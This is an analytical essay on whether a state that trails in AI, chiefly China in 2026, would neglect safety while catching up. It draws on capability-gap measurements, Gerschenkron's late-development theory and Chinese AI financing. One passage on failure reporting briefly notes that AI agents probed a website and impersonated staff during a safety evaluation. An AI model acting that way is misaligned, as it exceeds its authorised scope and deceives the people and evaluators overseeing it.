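# How a lagging power's catch-up strategy would shape its AI safety culture

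## What a lagging power is and what safety culture means

A lagging power is a state whose best artificial intelligence (AI) systems trail the leader's and whose government wants to close the gap. Late developers, countries that industrialised after others and could borrow their technology, faced a similar problem with steel, railways and chemicals. Many used state banks, concentrated investment and crash programmes, which are state projects with a fixed goal, an urgent deadline and priority for money and people. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that the further behind a country started, the more it relied on such institutions. If a state that is behind in AI tries to catch up in the same way, how carefully will it build its systems?

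In the pessimistic account, a government that sees itself falling behind picks institutions that can move money quickly towards one goal. The people who run these institutions judge laboratories by how fast they close the gap with the leader. Managers and researchers then have reason to count a month of safety testing as a month lost. The habits they form eventually affect how thoroughly a laboratory tests a model before release, what it discloses about failures, and whether its government will accept international limits that might keep the country in second place.

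Any step in this chain can fail. A government may be behind and still leave the work to private companies. The state may also inspect the laboratories it funds. A trailing laboratory may test carefully because it would lose customers or official favour after an accident. If trailing laboratories are careless, a shortage of chips or the country's politics could explain it as well as the lag does. Testing the chain requires knowing how far behind the follower is and what would count as careful.

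### The gap in late 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2026 American companies make them, and China is the closest follower. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reported on 8 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places in the ranking kept by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points. The highest-ranked Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, released five days earlier, was twelfth with 47.

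The lead had looked much smaller in the summer. In July the Beijing startup Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which entered the same ranking in third place. Until then, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had slipped to ninth by mid-September, and quoted the China specialist Samm Sacks calling the gap "narrow and fragile".

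Part of the change since then comes from a new index. In January the best Chinese model was only four points behind, but Artificial Analysis replaced its index on 27 October. Tests whose questions or answers are not public now make up 60% of the weight, up from 45%, so it is harder for a developer to train for the test. Four complex tasks that a model must carry out largely on its own make up 55% of the weight. When the new index appeared, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on autonomous research and China's DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%. It is therefore cleaner to compare scores from late October onward. Between then and 8 December, by Huxiu's figures, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18. That is a real increase, but it covers about six weeks in which all three American companies happened to release new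 models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, gives a longer, steadier record of the gap between American and Chinese models. It comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. From 2023 through December 2025, every model at the frontier was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap stayed between four and 14 months.

### What "months behind" measures

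A figure in months usually answers a backward-looking question: how long ago did the leader have a model as good as the follower's best one now? The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known as CAISI, works it out with a method from school testing, item response theory. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

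P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates each model's capability and each task's difficulty from a large table of results. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and every 400 points of added capability multiply the odds of success by ten. CAISI then finds when an American model first reached the follower's level.

CAISI (2026) applied the method to DeepSeek V4 Pro, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about fourteen times better. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at eight months. DeepSeek's own published results implied a lag of about two months. The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement. V4 answered 90% of a public set of science questions correctly, against 96%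 for GPT-5.5, but scored 44% against 78% on a software test that CAISI had kept private.

The lag also differs by subject. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June 2026, matched an American model from December 2025 overall but one from February 2026 on hacking. Kimi K3, by contrast, beat every American rival at building web pages, but the *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, found it well behind the leading models on hacking. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in about 20.

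Even estimates of one model's overall lag can differ by months, depending on the index used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) put Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, and a little over five months behind on a preliminary Epoch score. The Epoch score is a more trustworthy measure of general ability because Epoch accounts for how hard each test is, whereas Artificial Analysis set its weights by hand and favoured short coding and agent tasks.

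Percentages are even harder to interpret. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) relayed the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6% for June, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a gap of around 3%. Expressed as a percentage, the gap in the December scores on the new Artificial Analysis index is 28%. Scores on an easy test bunch together near the top, so a small percentage gap may only mean that the test no longer distinguishes the best models.

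A government deciding whether to race may care more about how long the follower will need to match what the leader has today. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would need about 11 months, with a range of roughly nine to 14. That is about twice the backward-looking figure for Kimi K3, though the projection relies on an estimated score for Mythos and assumes that past trends will continue.

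All of these comparisons use public release dates, but laboratories have their models earlier. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, while the public got a model of similar strength, Claude Fable 5, only in June. If a Chinese company had matched Fable 5 on the day Moonshot announced Kimi K3, it would have been five weeks behind by public release but nearly five months behind by internal access. scaling01 also guesses that American laboratories' more thorough safety testing hides about another month of their lead. If so, public dates understate the gap when the leader tests for longer or the follower skips tests.

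China is much further behind in chips than in models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huxiu cites a forecast by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that OpenAI and Anthropic will each end 2026 with computing power equal to 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips. That is five times what ByteDance's main AI team has and more than 36 times what DeepSeek has.

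Laboratories with so little hardware can stay within months of the leader because they can see which approaches worked and can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates homegrown capability, built on domestic chips, talent and data, from capability derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and similar routes. Its preferred question is what the gap would become if American companies slowed down. The more Chinese progress depends on American models, the more it would slow along with them, and rankings don't show how large that dependence is.

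China's position looks different again when measured by deployment, the use of AI in ordinary work and products. China is strong in consumer use. Tencent's chatbot passed 50 million daily users during the Lunar New Year holiday, according to Remler (2026) in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. But Chinese models have lost much of their price advantage. In December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 per task on the Artificial Analysis tests, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 and scored 15 points lower. AI use inside the laboratories may matter most for the race. At OpenAI, AI agents did the equivalent of 5.7 working days per researcher per day in October, up from half a day in May, according to company figures reported by Huxiu. If such work speeds up research as much as OpenAI hopes, the lag in months will grow.

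Remler argues that policy built on rankings breeds complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it narrows, and that governments should instead ask what Chinese systems can already do. This seems right for safety, because a second-best model can clearly still be dangerous, so the care its makers take matters whatever its rank. Kimi K3, for example, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

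### Safety culture and its visible signs

The phrase "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, used it in its report on the April 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl. In 1991 the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make safety an overriding priority, so that safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance". In 1992 the group revised its account of Chernobyl, which had mostly blamed operators for breaking rules, and gave far more weight to the reactor's design and the institutions around it. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had found in 1983 that inserting the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly raise its power. Other plants heard about the problem, but nobody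 fixed the reactors before the Chernobyl accident.

Safety culture therefore covers designers, managers and regulators as well as conscientious staff, and whether a warning reaches someone able and willing to act on it. For an AI developer, it is the shared habits and priorities that decide whether the organisation acts on safety concerns when doing so takes time or money. Outsiders cannot observe attitudes, but the nuclear group held that attitudes leave traces an inspector can check. Four of these traces apply to AI.

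Testing before release is the easiest to look for. The tests that count look for serious harm, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. CAISI noted that Z.ai had published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking, security against hijacking or safeguards. This is only weak evidence that Z.ai did not test, since a company may test without publishing. Official approval, on the other hand, can make a company look more careful than it is. Chinese rules require a security assessment before a public launch, but Remler regards the system as an instrument of political control, and passing a test for forbidden opinions is little evidence that a model lacks dangerous abilities.

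Someone must also have the power to stop a release. A job title is weak evidence of that power, and the best evidence is a launch that a company delayed or cancelled to its own disadvantage. Even then, the motive may be unclear. scaling01 suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic held back their strongest models in mid-2026 because of legal uncertainty over hacking and weapons risks. If so, someone at each company was able to stop a release, but may not have done so out of concern for safety.

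Failure reporting is the sign of safety culture that outsiders most easily misread, because an organisation that publishes many incidents may be careless or unusually honest. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a report on AI agents that had probed its website and impersonated staff during another organisation's safety evaluation. The public learned of that failure from Epoch AI, the target. A laboratory should be judged on whether it reports such events itself, how soon it does so, and what it changes afterwards.

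The last sign is how many people and how much computing power and time a laboratory gives to safety research. The gap in chips complicates comparisons. If OpenAI and DeepSeek each set aside 1% of their computing power for safety, then under the forecast cited above OpenAI would have the equivalent of 18,000 B300 chips for it and DeepSeek at most 500. The share shows how much a laboratory cares about safety, but the absolute amount limits what its researchers can find out. A trailing laboratory could set aside a large share and still have little computing power for safety research.

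### Why China is the main case

China fits both parts of the definition better than any other state. Its models are the closest to the frontier, and its government's current five-year plan puts AI first among frontier technologies. It also has many developers to compare. Remler counts at least seven with formidable systems (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu, now called Z.ai), and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes a rotating cast of dozens. If firms under the same government and with a similar lag treat safety very differently, the lag cannot fully explain how they treat it. Other countries trail too. France's Mistral scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, days after Alibaba reached 139. scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and talent but has shown no meaningful interest in competing seriously, which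 would make it a region that lags without a catch-up strategy. Japan, India, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea are also behind and have national AI programmes. South Korea is a democracy that industrialised late under heavy state direction.

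## How late developers have paid for and organised catching up

South Korea industrialised by a route that economic historians first described in studies of nineteenth-century Europe. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) argued that a country that starts late often grows at a different speed and with different institutions because it started late. Many scholars had assumed that poor countries would repeat the history of rich ones, as Marx did when he wrote that an industrial country shows a less developed one its own future. Gerschenkron called this view a half-truth. He described late starters as "backward", meaning that they trailed the leading economies of their day.

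### Why starting late calls for a different institution

A latecomer begins with an advantage, because it can buy methods that others spent decades working out. In *Russia*, his lecture notes on Russian industrialisation, Munro (2013) notes that by the late nineteenth century western machinery was both better and much cheaper than before. After the 1880s Russian factories were generally larger and more advanced than western ones, and their owners had no stock of obsolete equipment to use up. A country that is further behind stands to gain more from one large jump. In a review essay on Gerschenkron's book, Fishlow (2003) writes that the theory starts with the political tension that results, as people see what industry has done elsewhere and find stagnation at home harder to accept. In Russia the shock was defeat in the Crimean War of 1853–56, which showed that military security would depend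 on industry.

But the new technology came in large units. An English cotton spinner in the 1780s could start with a small mill and expand it with the profits. By the 1850s industrial growth depended on railways, coal mines and ironworks, which cost a great deal before they earned anything. Gerschenkron also thought that Russia was even shorter of skilled labour than of capital, since serfdom had left few people with the education for factory work. Large mechanised plants needed fewer skilled workers for a given output, which was another reason to build them.

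The later a country started to industrialise, the more a modern plant cost, and private investors could seldom raise enough. Savings were small and scattered, and the landowners who held much of the money distrusted industry. Some institution had to make up the shortfall, and Gerschenkron argued that the size of the shortfall determined which one.

Britain had hardly any gap to fill. Its early factory owners used their own money, their partners' money and reinvested profits. They borrowed from banks mainly for working capital, the short-term money that pays for materials and wages.

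Germany was moderately backward in the mid-nineteenth century and relied on universal banks, which took deposits and made ordinary loans but also invested in industry. *German Banking and Commercial-Financial Organization* (Munro, 2013) explains how they worked. Landowners who would never have bought shares in an ironworks trusted the banks with their savings. The banks gave industrial firms formally short-term credit, but renewed it so often that firms could use it to pay for plant and machinery. They also sold the firms' shares to the public. When borrowers put up shares as collateral, the banks received the voting rights and used them to place their own people on company boards. Deutsche Bank alone had representatives on 159 boards.

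In Russia, which was further behind, banks could not finance industry at first because too few people had savings or trusted anyone with them. Only the state could raise enough money, through taxes and foreign loans. *Imperial Russia was doing fine without the Soviets*, an essay on the Progress Forum website, lists the tools that Gerschenkron emphasised. The state built and owned railways, guaranteed loans to private lines, helped to raise money in European capitals, put tariffs on imports, and reserved orders for steel, railway and military equipment for domestic producers. Munro notes that it owned almost no industrial enterprises apart from the railways. It mostly got factories built by guaranteeing their owners a customer and protecting them from foreign competitors.

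*Backwardness and the Role of Banking in Nineteenth-Century European Industrialization* (Good, 1973) sets out the expected sequence, in which the state and banks each finance industry only temporarily. In a very backward country, the state would pay for the first burst of growth, banks would take over in the next stage, and firms would finally finance themselves. A moderately backward country would start with the banks, and an advanced one would need neither the state nor the banks.

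Barsby (1969), in *Economic Backwardness and the Characteristics of Development*, lists six claims that historians can check against figures. They concern a country's "great spurt", its first period of rapid industrial growth. The more backward a European country was just before its spurt,

- the faster its manufacturing grew afterwards;
- the larger its plants and firms were;
- the more it favoured producers' goods, such as steel and machinery, over consumers' goods;
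- the more slowly its people's consumption rose;
- the more it relied on special institutions, such as investment banks and the state;
- the less its farming contributed to growth.

Gerschenkron also argued that the more backward a country was, the more coercive and comprehensive these special institutions became. Taxes that hold down household spending are the clearest example, and they connect the claim about institutions with the one about consumption.

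### How East Asian states made firms perform

Gerschenkron's theory explains where the money comes from but explains less about how a state stops firms from wasting it. Three studies of East Asia examined that problem.

The political scientist Chalmers Johnson studied Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982). He called Japan a "developmental state", one whose officials treat economic growth as their main task and have the authority to pursue it. The ministry had a small, highly selected staff, owned little and worked through permissions. Until 1964 a company that wanted to license foreign technology needed official approval for the foreign currency, so the ministry could decide who got the technology and on what terms. It could add a loan from the Japan Development Bank, a tax break or a quiet warning. Officials sometimes misjudged badly.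 In 1953 they took months to release the $25,000 that the young company now called Sony needed for its licence to make transistors.

In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), a study of South Korea, the economist Alice Amsden argued that late industrialisers grow by learning, because they start with no new products or processes of their own. Their firms cannot compete without subsidies while they learn. All governments give subsidies, but Amsden thought Korea's did better than most because it demanded measurable results in return.

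Korean export credit shows the bargain in practice. Park Chung-hee, an army general, seized power in 1961, and within months the government took control of the commercial banks. From 1966 to 1972 an exporter could borrow at about 6% a year, while an ordinary bank loan cost about 23% and informal lenders charged more than 50%. Prices were rising by more than 10% a year, so the exporter repaid less in real terms than it had borrowed. A firm qualified by showing an export order. Officials set export targets, and Park chaired monthly meetings that compared results with them. Exports were a good test because they depended on foreign customers, so Korean officials could not easily inflate a favoured firm's sales.

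A firm that fell behind could lose its credit and, in the worst case, its business. Amsden's example is Shinjin, South Korea's largest carmaker in the late 1960s, which could not pay its debts after the 1973 oil shock and competition from a successful Hyundai model. In 1976 the Korea Development Bank, a policy bank (a state-owned bank that lends for government goals as well as for profit), took over Shinjin's half of a joint venture with General Motors. Two years later it transferred the stake to Daewoo, another business group. The owner lost the company, but the factory and its workers kept making cars. Threatening to replace an owner was more believable than threatening to close a plant, because a closure would have hurt the government's own plans.

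The system seemed to work, as Korea's exports rose from about $55 million in 1962 to $10 billion in 1977. It is hard to tell how much of this growth the credit caused, because Korea also had cheap, well-educated labour and open access to the American market. The government could also withdraw credit for disloyalty, not only for poor results. In 1985 it had the banks cut off Kukje, one of the ten largest business groups. Kukje had heavy debts, but its chairman had also given too little to a foundation linked to the president. In 1993 the Constitutional Court ruled the group's break-up unconstitutional.

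Taiwan divided the work differently, as the political economist Robert Wade showed in *Governing the Market* (1990). State companies made steel, fuel and basic chemicals, and many small private firms did most of the exporting. In electronics the government used a public laboratory, the Industrial Technology Research Institute, which licensed chip-making technology from the American company RCA in 1976, trained engineers and then turned the project into a company. In 1987 a government fund put up just under half of the capital for a second company, TSMC, which now makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Wade distinguished between a state that leads the market, by backing investments private firms would not have made, and one that follows it, by helping with investments they were making anyway. Budget figures alone are not enough to tell which a state is doing, because it can spend heavily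 on an industry and change very little.

### What catch-up institutions do badly

Performance targets work only if firms believe they will suffer if they fail. The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for situations in which managers expect someone else to cover their losses. Catch-up institutions tend to create this expectation. The state picks an industry because the country needs it, the plants are very large, and state banks have lent so much that a borrower's failure would ruin the banks too. Managers who understand this can borrow and expand without much fear. By the end of 1997, during Korea's financial crisis, the debts of its 30 largest groups averaged more than five times their own capital. Daewoo, which had gained from Shinjin's punishment in 1978, collapsed in 1999 owing more than $50 billion. So the discipline that Amsden described was real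 but did not last, partly because the groups it rewarded grew too large for the state to punish.

Capacity also gets duplicated because when a government announces a favoured industry and offers cheap loans, every large firm has a reason to enter, whether or not the market has room. Korea began a drive into heavy industry and chemicals in 1973. By the end of the decade, several groups were building plants to make power-station equipment, with far more capacity than the country could use, and in 1980 the government forced them to merge these businesses under state control. Officials could have licensed one producer from the start, but they spotted poor performers by comparing firms, and would have had no second firm to compare it with.

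Banks can misdirect money as well. According to the University of Toronto's *Summaries of Lectures in ECO 303Y1*, Gerschenkron's later critics mainly argued that the great German banks favoured their own clients and held back rival sources of finance. If so, an institution that makes up for a weak capital market may also prevent that market from developing.

Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, argues that central direction suits catching up but is less suited to the frontier, where a country has nothing left to copy and needs decentralised experiment. A planner who wants a steel industry knows what a good steelworks looks like and can measure progress towards it. At the frontier nobody knows which design will succeed, so many people have to try different things, and most will fail. Governments find this hard to organise, and the officials and companies that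 benefited from the old system resist changing it.

Frey's main cases come from the computer age. The Soviet Union had plenty of scientific talent and built a would-be Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, near Moscow, but government officials controlled the work there. Japan's closely coordinated firms were very good at improving products that others had invented. Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones by 1980, and about two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving processes. When software became the main source of advantage, the same coordination kept out new firms. Western Europe had worked through its backlog of American methods to adopt by the 1970s, and French planners, who had coped well with predictable change, could no longer forecast where to invest.

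Frey's argument is persuasive as a pattern, though each country's slowdown has other possible causes. Japan, for example, had a property and stock market crash in the early 1990s. Some catch-up institutions also produced firms that reached the frontier and stayed there, such as TSMC and Korea's Samsung. Both succeeded mainly in manufacturing, where steady improvement of a known process matters a great deal, so they limit the argument more than they refute it.

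Frey's argument is weaker on AI than on history. Frey doubts that making language models larger will produce major breakthroughs, and cites their score of about 5% on ARC, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. But OpenAI's o3 model had already scored above 75% on the original version of that test in December 2024. If progress comes largely from computing power and known methods, a state good at concentrating resources is less handicapped than Frey suggests. Frey also observes that Chinese firms without strong political connections, such as DeepSeek, have been the most innovative, and that tighter party control now threatens them. But he sees a similar danger in the United States, where a few large companies dominate, so his claim about concentration is not specific to lagging powers.

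### How well the theory fits the record

Neither Gerschenkron nor Amsden accurately describes the industrialisation of Japan, though it is often the first example given of state-driven late development. Silk and cotton, both consumer goods, led its early growth, whereas Gerschenkron expected heavy industry to lead. He also expected machinery to replace labour, but Japan's private mill owners saved capital by employing many young women and running their machines day and night. The government opened model factories in the 1870s but sold most of them in the 1880s. Treaties with the western powers kept it from setting its own tariffs freely until 1911, and it did not give textile firms the subsidies tied to measured results that Amsden's model requires. It did promote steel and shipbuilding, largely for military reasons. The powerful ministry that Johnson describes belongs to a later period,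 when Japan already had an industrial base.

The Japanese case also points to a weakness in how scholars define a developmental state. Amsden lists building infrastructure, setting technical standards and protecting home producers among the things such a state does. Nearly every government does some of this, and Britain protected its own textile makers before it began promoting free trade. Unless scholars specify how much intervention makes a state developmental, they can count any successful country as evidence for the theory.

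The economic historian Paul Gregory has disputed even the Russian case, arguing that markets did more than the state to produce growth under the last tsars. Fishlow criticises Gerschenkron more broadly for paying little attention to the groups that try to capture an interventionist state, and for building his theory mainly on successes, although Gerschenkron did treat Austria as a failure. Many governments have set up development banks and protected industries without catching up, so a study of successful countries will exaggerate what these institutions achieve, though they may still help.

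Five years after his book appeared, Gerschenkron warned economic historians against extending his theory from Europe to the rest of the world, according to Gardiner (2022), a school paper on whether the theory fits other continents. He thought the combined differences in politics, society, resources and available technology would be too great.

Tests within Europe give mixed results. Barsby tested three of the six claims. Gardiner reports that Barsby found faster manufacturing growth and more emphasis on producers' goods in more backward countries, but that farm productivity did not follow the predicted pattern. Good notes from the same study that the later countries seem to have adopted modern machinery gradually, before their spurts began, which weakens the idea of a single leap.

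Good tested the role of banks in eight countries. If Gerschenkron's theory is right, banks should matter most in moderately backward countries, since advanced countries don't need them and very backward ones must wait for the state. Good compared the banks' total assets with national output at the start of each country's industrial spurt and 20 years later. In Germany the ratio rose from 0.05 to 0.16, or 6.3% a year, against 2.4% in England and 1.3% in Russia. This fits the theory, but Germany's banks were still smaller relative to the economy than England's (0.30) or Russia's (0.23). France, also moderately backward, had small, slow-growing banks. Good concluded that the theory survives only if banks mattered because they guided firms, which the size of their assets does not measure. It is also possible that German banks grew quickly because industry was already growing and needed them.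 Munro leans towards this view, at least for the later decades.

*European Patterns of Development in Historical Perspective* (Prados de la Escosura, 2007) used data on 18 countries from 1850 to 1990 to estimate how an economy's structure normally changes as income rises, and to test whether latecomers differed from earlier developers at the same income. Britain reached an income of $4,000 a head, in 1990 prices, in the 1890s. In the pattern for the years before 1914, a country at that income invested 13.3% of its output, while private consumption took 79.4% and government consumption 7.6%. In the pattern for the whole period, which includes countries that reached that income later, investment was 16.5%, private consumption 72.5% and government consumption 11.9%.

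These differences fit the claims about investment and squeezed consumption. A direct comparison of early and late starters over the whole period gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the differences only reflect the twentieth century, when governments grew almost everywhere. The evidence on institutions is thinner. Government consumption includes things like teachers' and soldiers' pay, so a high figure does not show that the state financed industry. Prados de la Escosura acknowledges that his method leaves out investment banks and much of the state's role, and he excluded communist economies, where compulsion was strongest.

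More recent data suggest that the advantages of backwardness have a limit. *Backwardness, Industrialisation and Economic Development in Europe*, which uses industry-level data from 1963 to 2011, found that incomes converged mostly in mildly backward countries, while very backward regions such as the Balkans struggled. A country that is far behind has more to copy, but it also needs engineers, managers and working institutions to copy it.

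| Claim about more backward countries | Evidence | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Industry grows faster | Barsby and Prados de la Escosura support it | Holds best for countries that are mildly behind |
| Plants and firms are larger | Only indirect evidence, from investment rates | Plausible, largely untested |
| Producers' goods come first | Some support in Europe, but early Japan contradicts it | Partly holds |
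| Consumption is held down | Prados de la Escosura supports it | Holds in Europe |
| Banks or the state fill the gap | Good finds growth in the right places but not size | Common, but the form varies |
| Farming contributes less | Barsby and Prados de la Escosura disagree | Disputed |

The claim about compulsion has the least direct support, because high investment and low consumption could result from families choosing to save as well as from heavy taxes.

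### What the theory predicts for AI

Gerschenkron's reasoning predicts state funding where projects are very large and private investors cannot or will not pay. It does not imply that every lagging power will put its AI laboratories under state control. In AI, it suggests state funding for chip factories, power supply and perhaps data centres. Training models is also expensive, but a rich internet company may be able to afford it. China trails by months in models and by much more in chips, so the state's role should be considerably larger in chips. If the government directs both equally closely, something other than the lag is probably responsible.

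The theory also predicts that the form of state support will depend on how far behind a power is. A power slightly behind should rely on banks, investment funds and guaranteed customers, as Germany did and as Russia did in the later stages of its catch-up. Direct spending from the state budget should matter more for a power far behind. Support should be tied to results that officials can count, and it should attract too many entrants, followed by pressure to merge them. Scarce inputs, such as advanced chips or electricity, should go to favoured projects at other users' expense. The state should step back as the gap closes. If it tightens control instead, that would count against the theory and in favour of a political explanation.

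Two differences make these predictions less certain. Nineteenth-century Russia could buy the best western machines, while American export controls restrict China's access to the best chips. A follower that cannot buy the equipment has to build an industry to make it, which takes far more capital and time than Gerschenkron's latecomers needed and gives the state a larger role. The frontier is also moving quickly. Western Europe took decades to use up its backlog of American methods, whereas a laboratory eight months behind has a small backlog, and the leader keeps adding to it. Frey's problem might therefore never fully arise if the follower stays close behind and can still see what the leader has done.

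None of Gerschenkron's six claims concerns safety, and the tests of them measured output, investment and bank assets. The pessimistic forecast about safety also assumes that officials would reward AI laboratories for speed as Korean officials rewarded firms for exports. But a policy bank that can take a company from its owner for missing a target could also cut off credit to a laboratory that hid a serious failure, provided that someone in the government was checking and wanted to know.

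## How a trailing state funds and directs frontier AI

China's leading AI developers mostly do not need credit from policy banks, so the banks have little power to discipline them by withholding it. In 2026 state banks put very large sums into construction and equipment, some of it for AI, but the developers raised most of their outside money by selling shares. At DeepSeek, the best-documented case, the largest outside investors are private companies. The state still has power over these developers, mainly because it controls things they need besides money.

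### What the banks pay for

China has three policy banks: the China Development Bank, the Export-Import Bank and the Agricultural Development Bank. By the end of October 2026 they had put 800 billion yuan (about $119 billion) into projects through "new policy-based financial instruments", which the government introduced in 2025 with a quota of 500 billion. Xinhua's *China issues 800 bln yuan via financial instruments to expand investment* (2026) reported that all of it was project capital, the money a project needs of its own before commercial banks will lend the rest. The China Development Bank's 365 billion yuan supported projects that will cost 5.5 trillion, about 15 times as much.

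There is no public figure for how much of this money was for AI. The China Development Bank reported 179 billion yuan for AI, the wider digital economy, green development, biomedicine and consumption combined. The Export-Import Bank gave nearly half of its 120 billion to emerging sectors such as AI, and the Agricultural Development Bank gave nearly 200 billion to a list that also includes drones and consumption. These amounts add up to just under 440 billion yuan, which is the most that could have gone to AI, and the true amount is probably far lower. The government also wanted to shore up slowing infrastructure investment, according to *China’s Policy Banks Complete 800 Billion Yuan Financing Push* (Fan, 2026). The banks would therefore probably have provided some of this money even if China had led the world in AI.

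Ordinary bank loans have an even looser connection to frontier laboratories. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, runs a relending scheme in which commercial banks lend to favoured borrowers and then refinance those loans with the central bank. In September, the central bank raised the scheme's limit from 1.2 trillion to 1.4 trillion yuan and began refinancing all of a qualifying loan instead of 60%, according to *股债贷协同发力 人工智能企业融资支持体系不断完善* (韩, 2026). By the end of that month, lending to small and medium-sized technology companies had grown 20.1% in a year, while total lending had grown less than 5%. But the likely borrower is a manufacturer buying AI software or new machines. A laboratory with years of losses ahead and few assets to pledge is a poor candidate for a bank loan.

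### Who buys shares in the laboratories

China's government created the National AI Industry Investment Fund in January 2025 to buy stakes in AI companies. Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025) put its capital at 60.06 billion yuan. 财新网's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) reported that the fund had disclosed three direct investments by October 2026. It put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek and 1.4 billion into Kling, the video-generation business of the short-video company Kuaishou, and joined a funding round at Moonshot. The two known amounts total 4% of the fund's capital.

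These stakes are very small. The state fund held about 0.28% of DeepSeek after the laboratory's first outside funding round, according to company records reported in July in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). Tencent held about ten times as much through a shared investment vehicle. The round also strengthened founder Liang Wenfeng's control of the company, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026).

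State-owned companies played a larger part in DeepSeek's second funding round in the autumn. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) put the reported total at 105.5 billion yuan, at a valuation of 615.5 billion. Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL each supplied about 9.6% of the money. China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, and an entity under the state-controlled broker Citic Securities each supplied 7.7%. China Mobile's share was about 8 billion yuan, eight times what the national AI fund had paid a few months earlier. Most of the known state money in DeepSeek therefore comes from businesses, at least some of which could use its models themselves, rather than from the fund the government set up to invest in AI.

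Government guidance funds, state-backed funds that take shares in companies in favoured industries, are a much larger pool. By 2022 officials had set up 2,107 of them with a combined target of $1.86 trillion. According to an industry report cited by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, they had raised only about half of that, $940 billion, so their targets are a poor guide to what they spend. The same caution applies to the national venture capital guidance fund announced in March 2025. The journalist Nover reported that officials expected it to attract $138 billion from local governments and private firms over 20 years, or about $7 billion a year for all the technologies it covers.

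Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* found that government venture funds put $912 billion into strategic industries over a decade. These funds operate in poorer regions as well as rich ones, often under local management, while private venture investors cluster along the rich coast. Government funds tend to choose firms that have produced less software, but those firms then grow faster. This is a way to build up an industry across a whole country, and most of the money has little to do with the few laboratories near the frontier.

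The state can also help AI companies raise money on the stock market without spending anything itself. In June 2026 the securities regulator extended a listing standard on Shanghai's STAR Market, which admits companies that aren't yet profitable, to developers of large AI models. Zhipu and MiniMax, whose shares already trade in Hong Kong, are now preparing mainland listings.

Private companies also fund much of the effort from their profits. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan over three years on cloud and AI infrastructure, more than six times the capital of the national AI fund. DeepSeek belongs to a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and took no outside money until 2026.

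### How state ownership and equity finance fit together

Two widely quoted statements about this system seem to conflict. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) cites the data provider Zerone's estimate that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. In December 2026, central bank governor Pan Gongsheng said major Chinese model developers rely more on equity and make relatively little use of complex debt, according to Xinhua's *China's central bank to strengthen financing support for AI companies* (2026).

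Zerone's figure and Pan's description can both be true, because Zerone measures who supplies the money and Pan was describing the form it takes. A state fund that buys shares fits both. Zerone's figure also covers far more than AI and leaves out what Alibaba spends from its own profits, so it does not mean that the state owns 90% of the laboratories. DeepSeek's records show that the state owns very little of that company.

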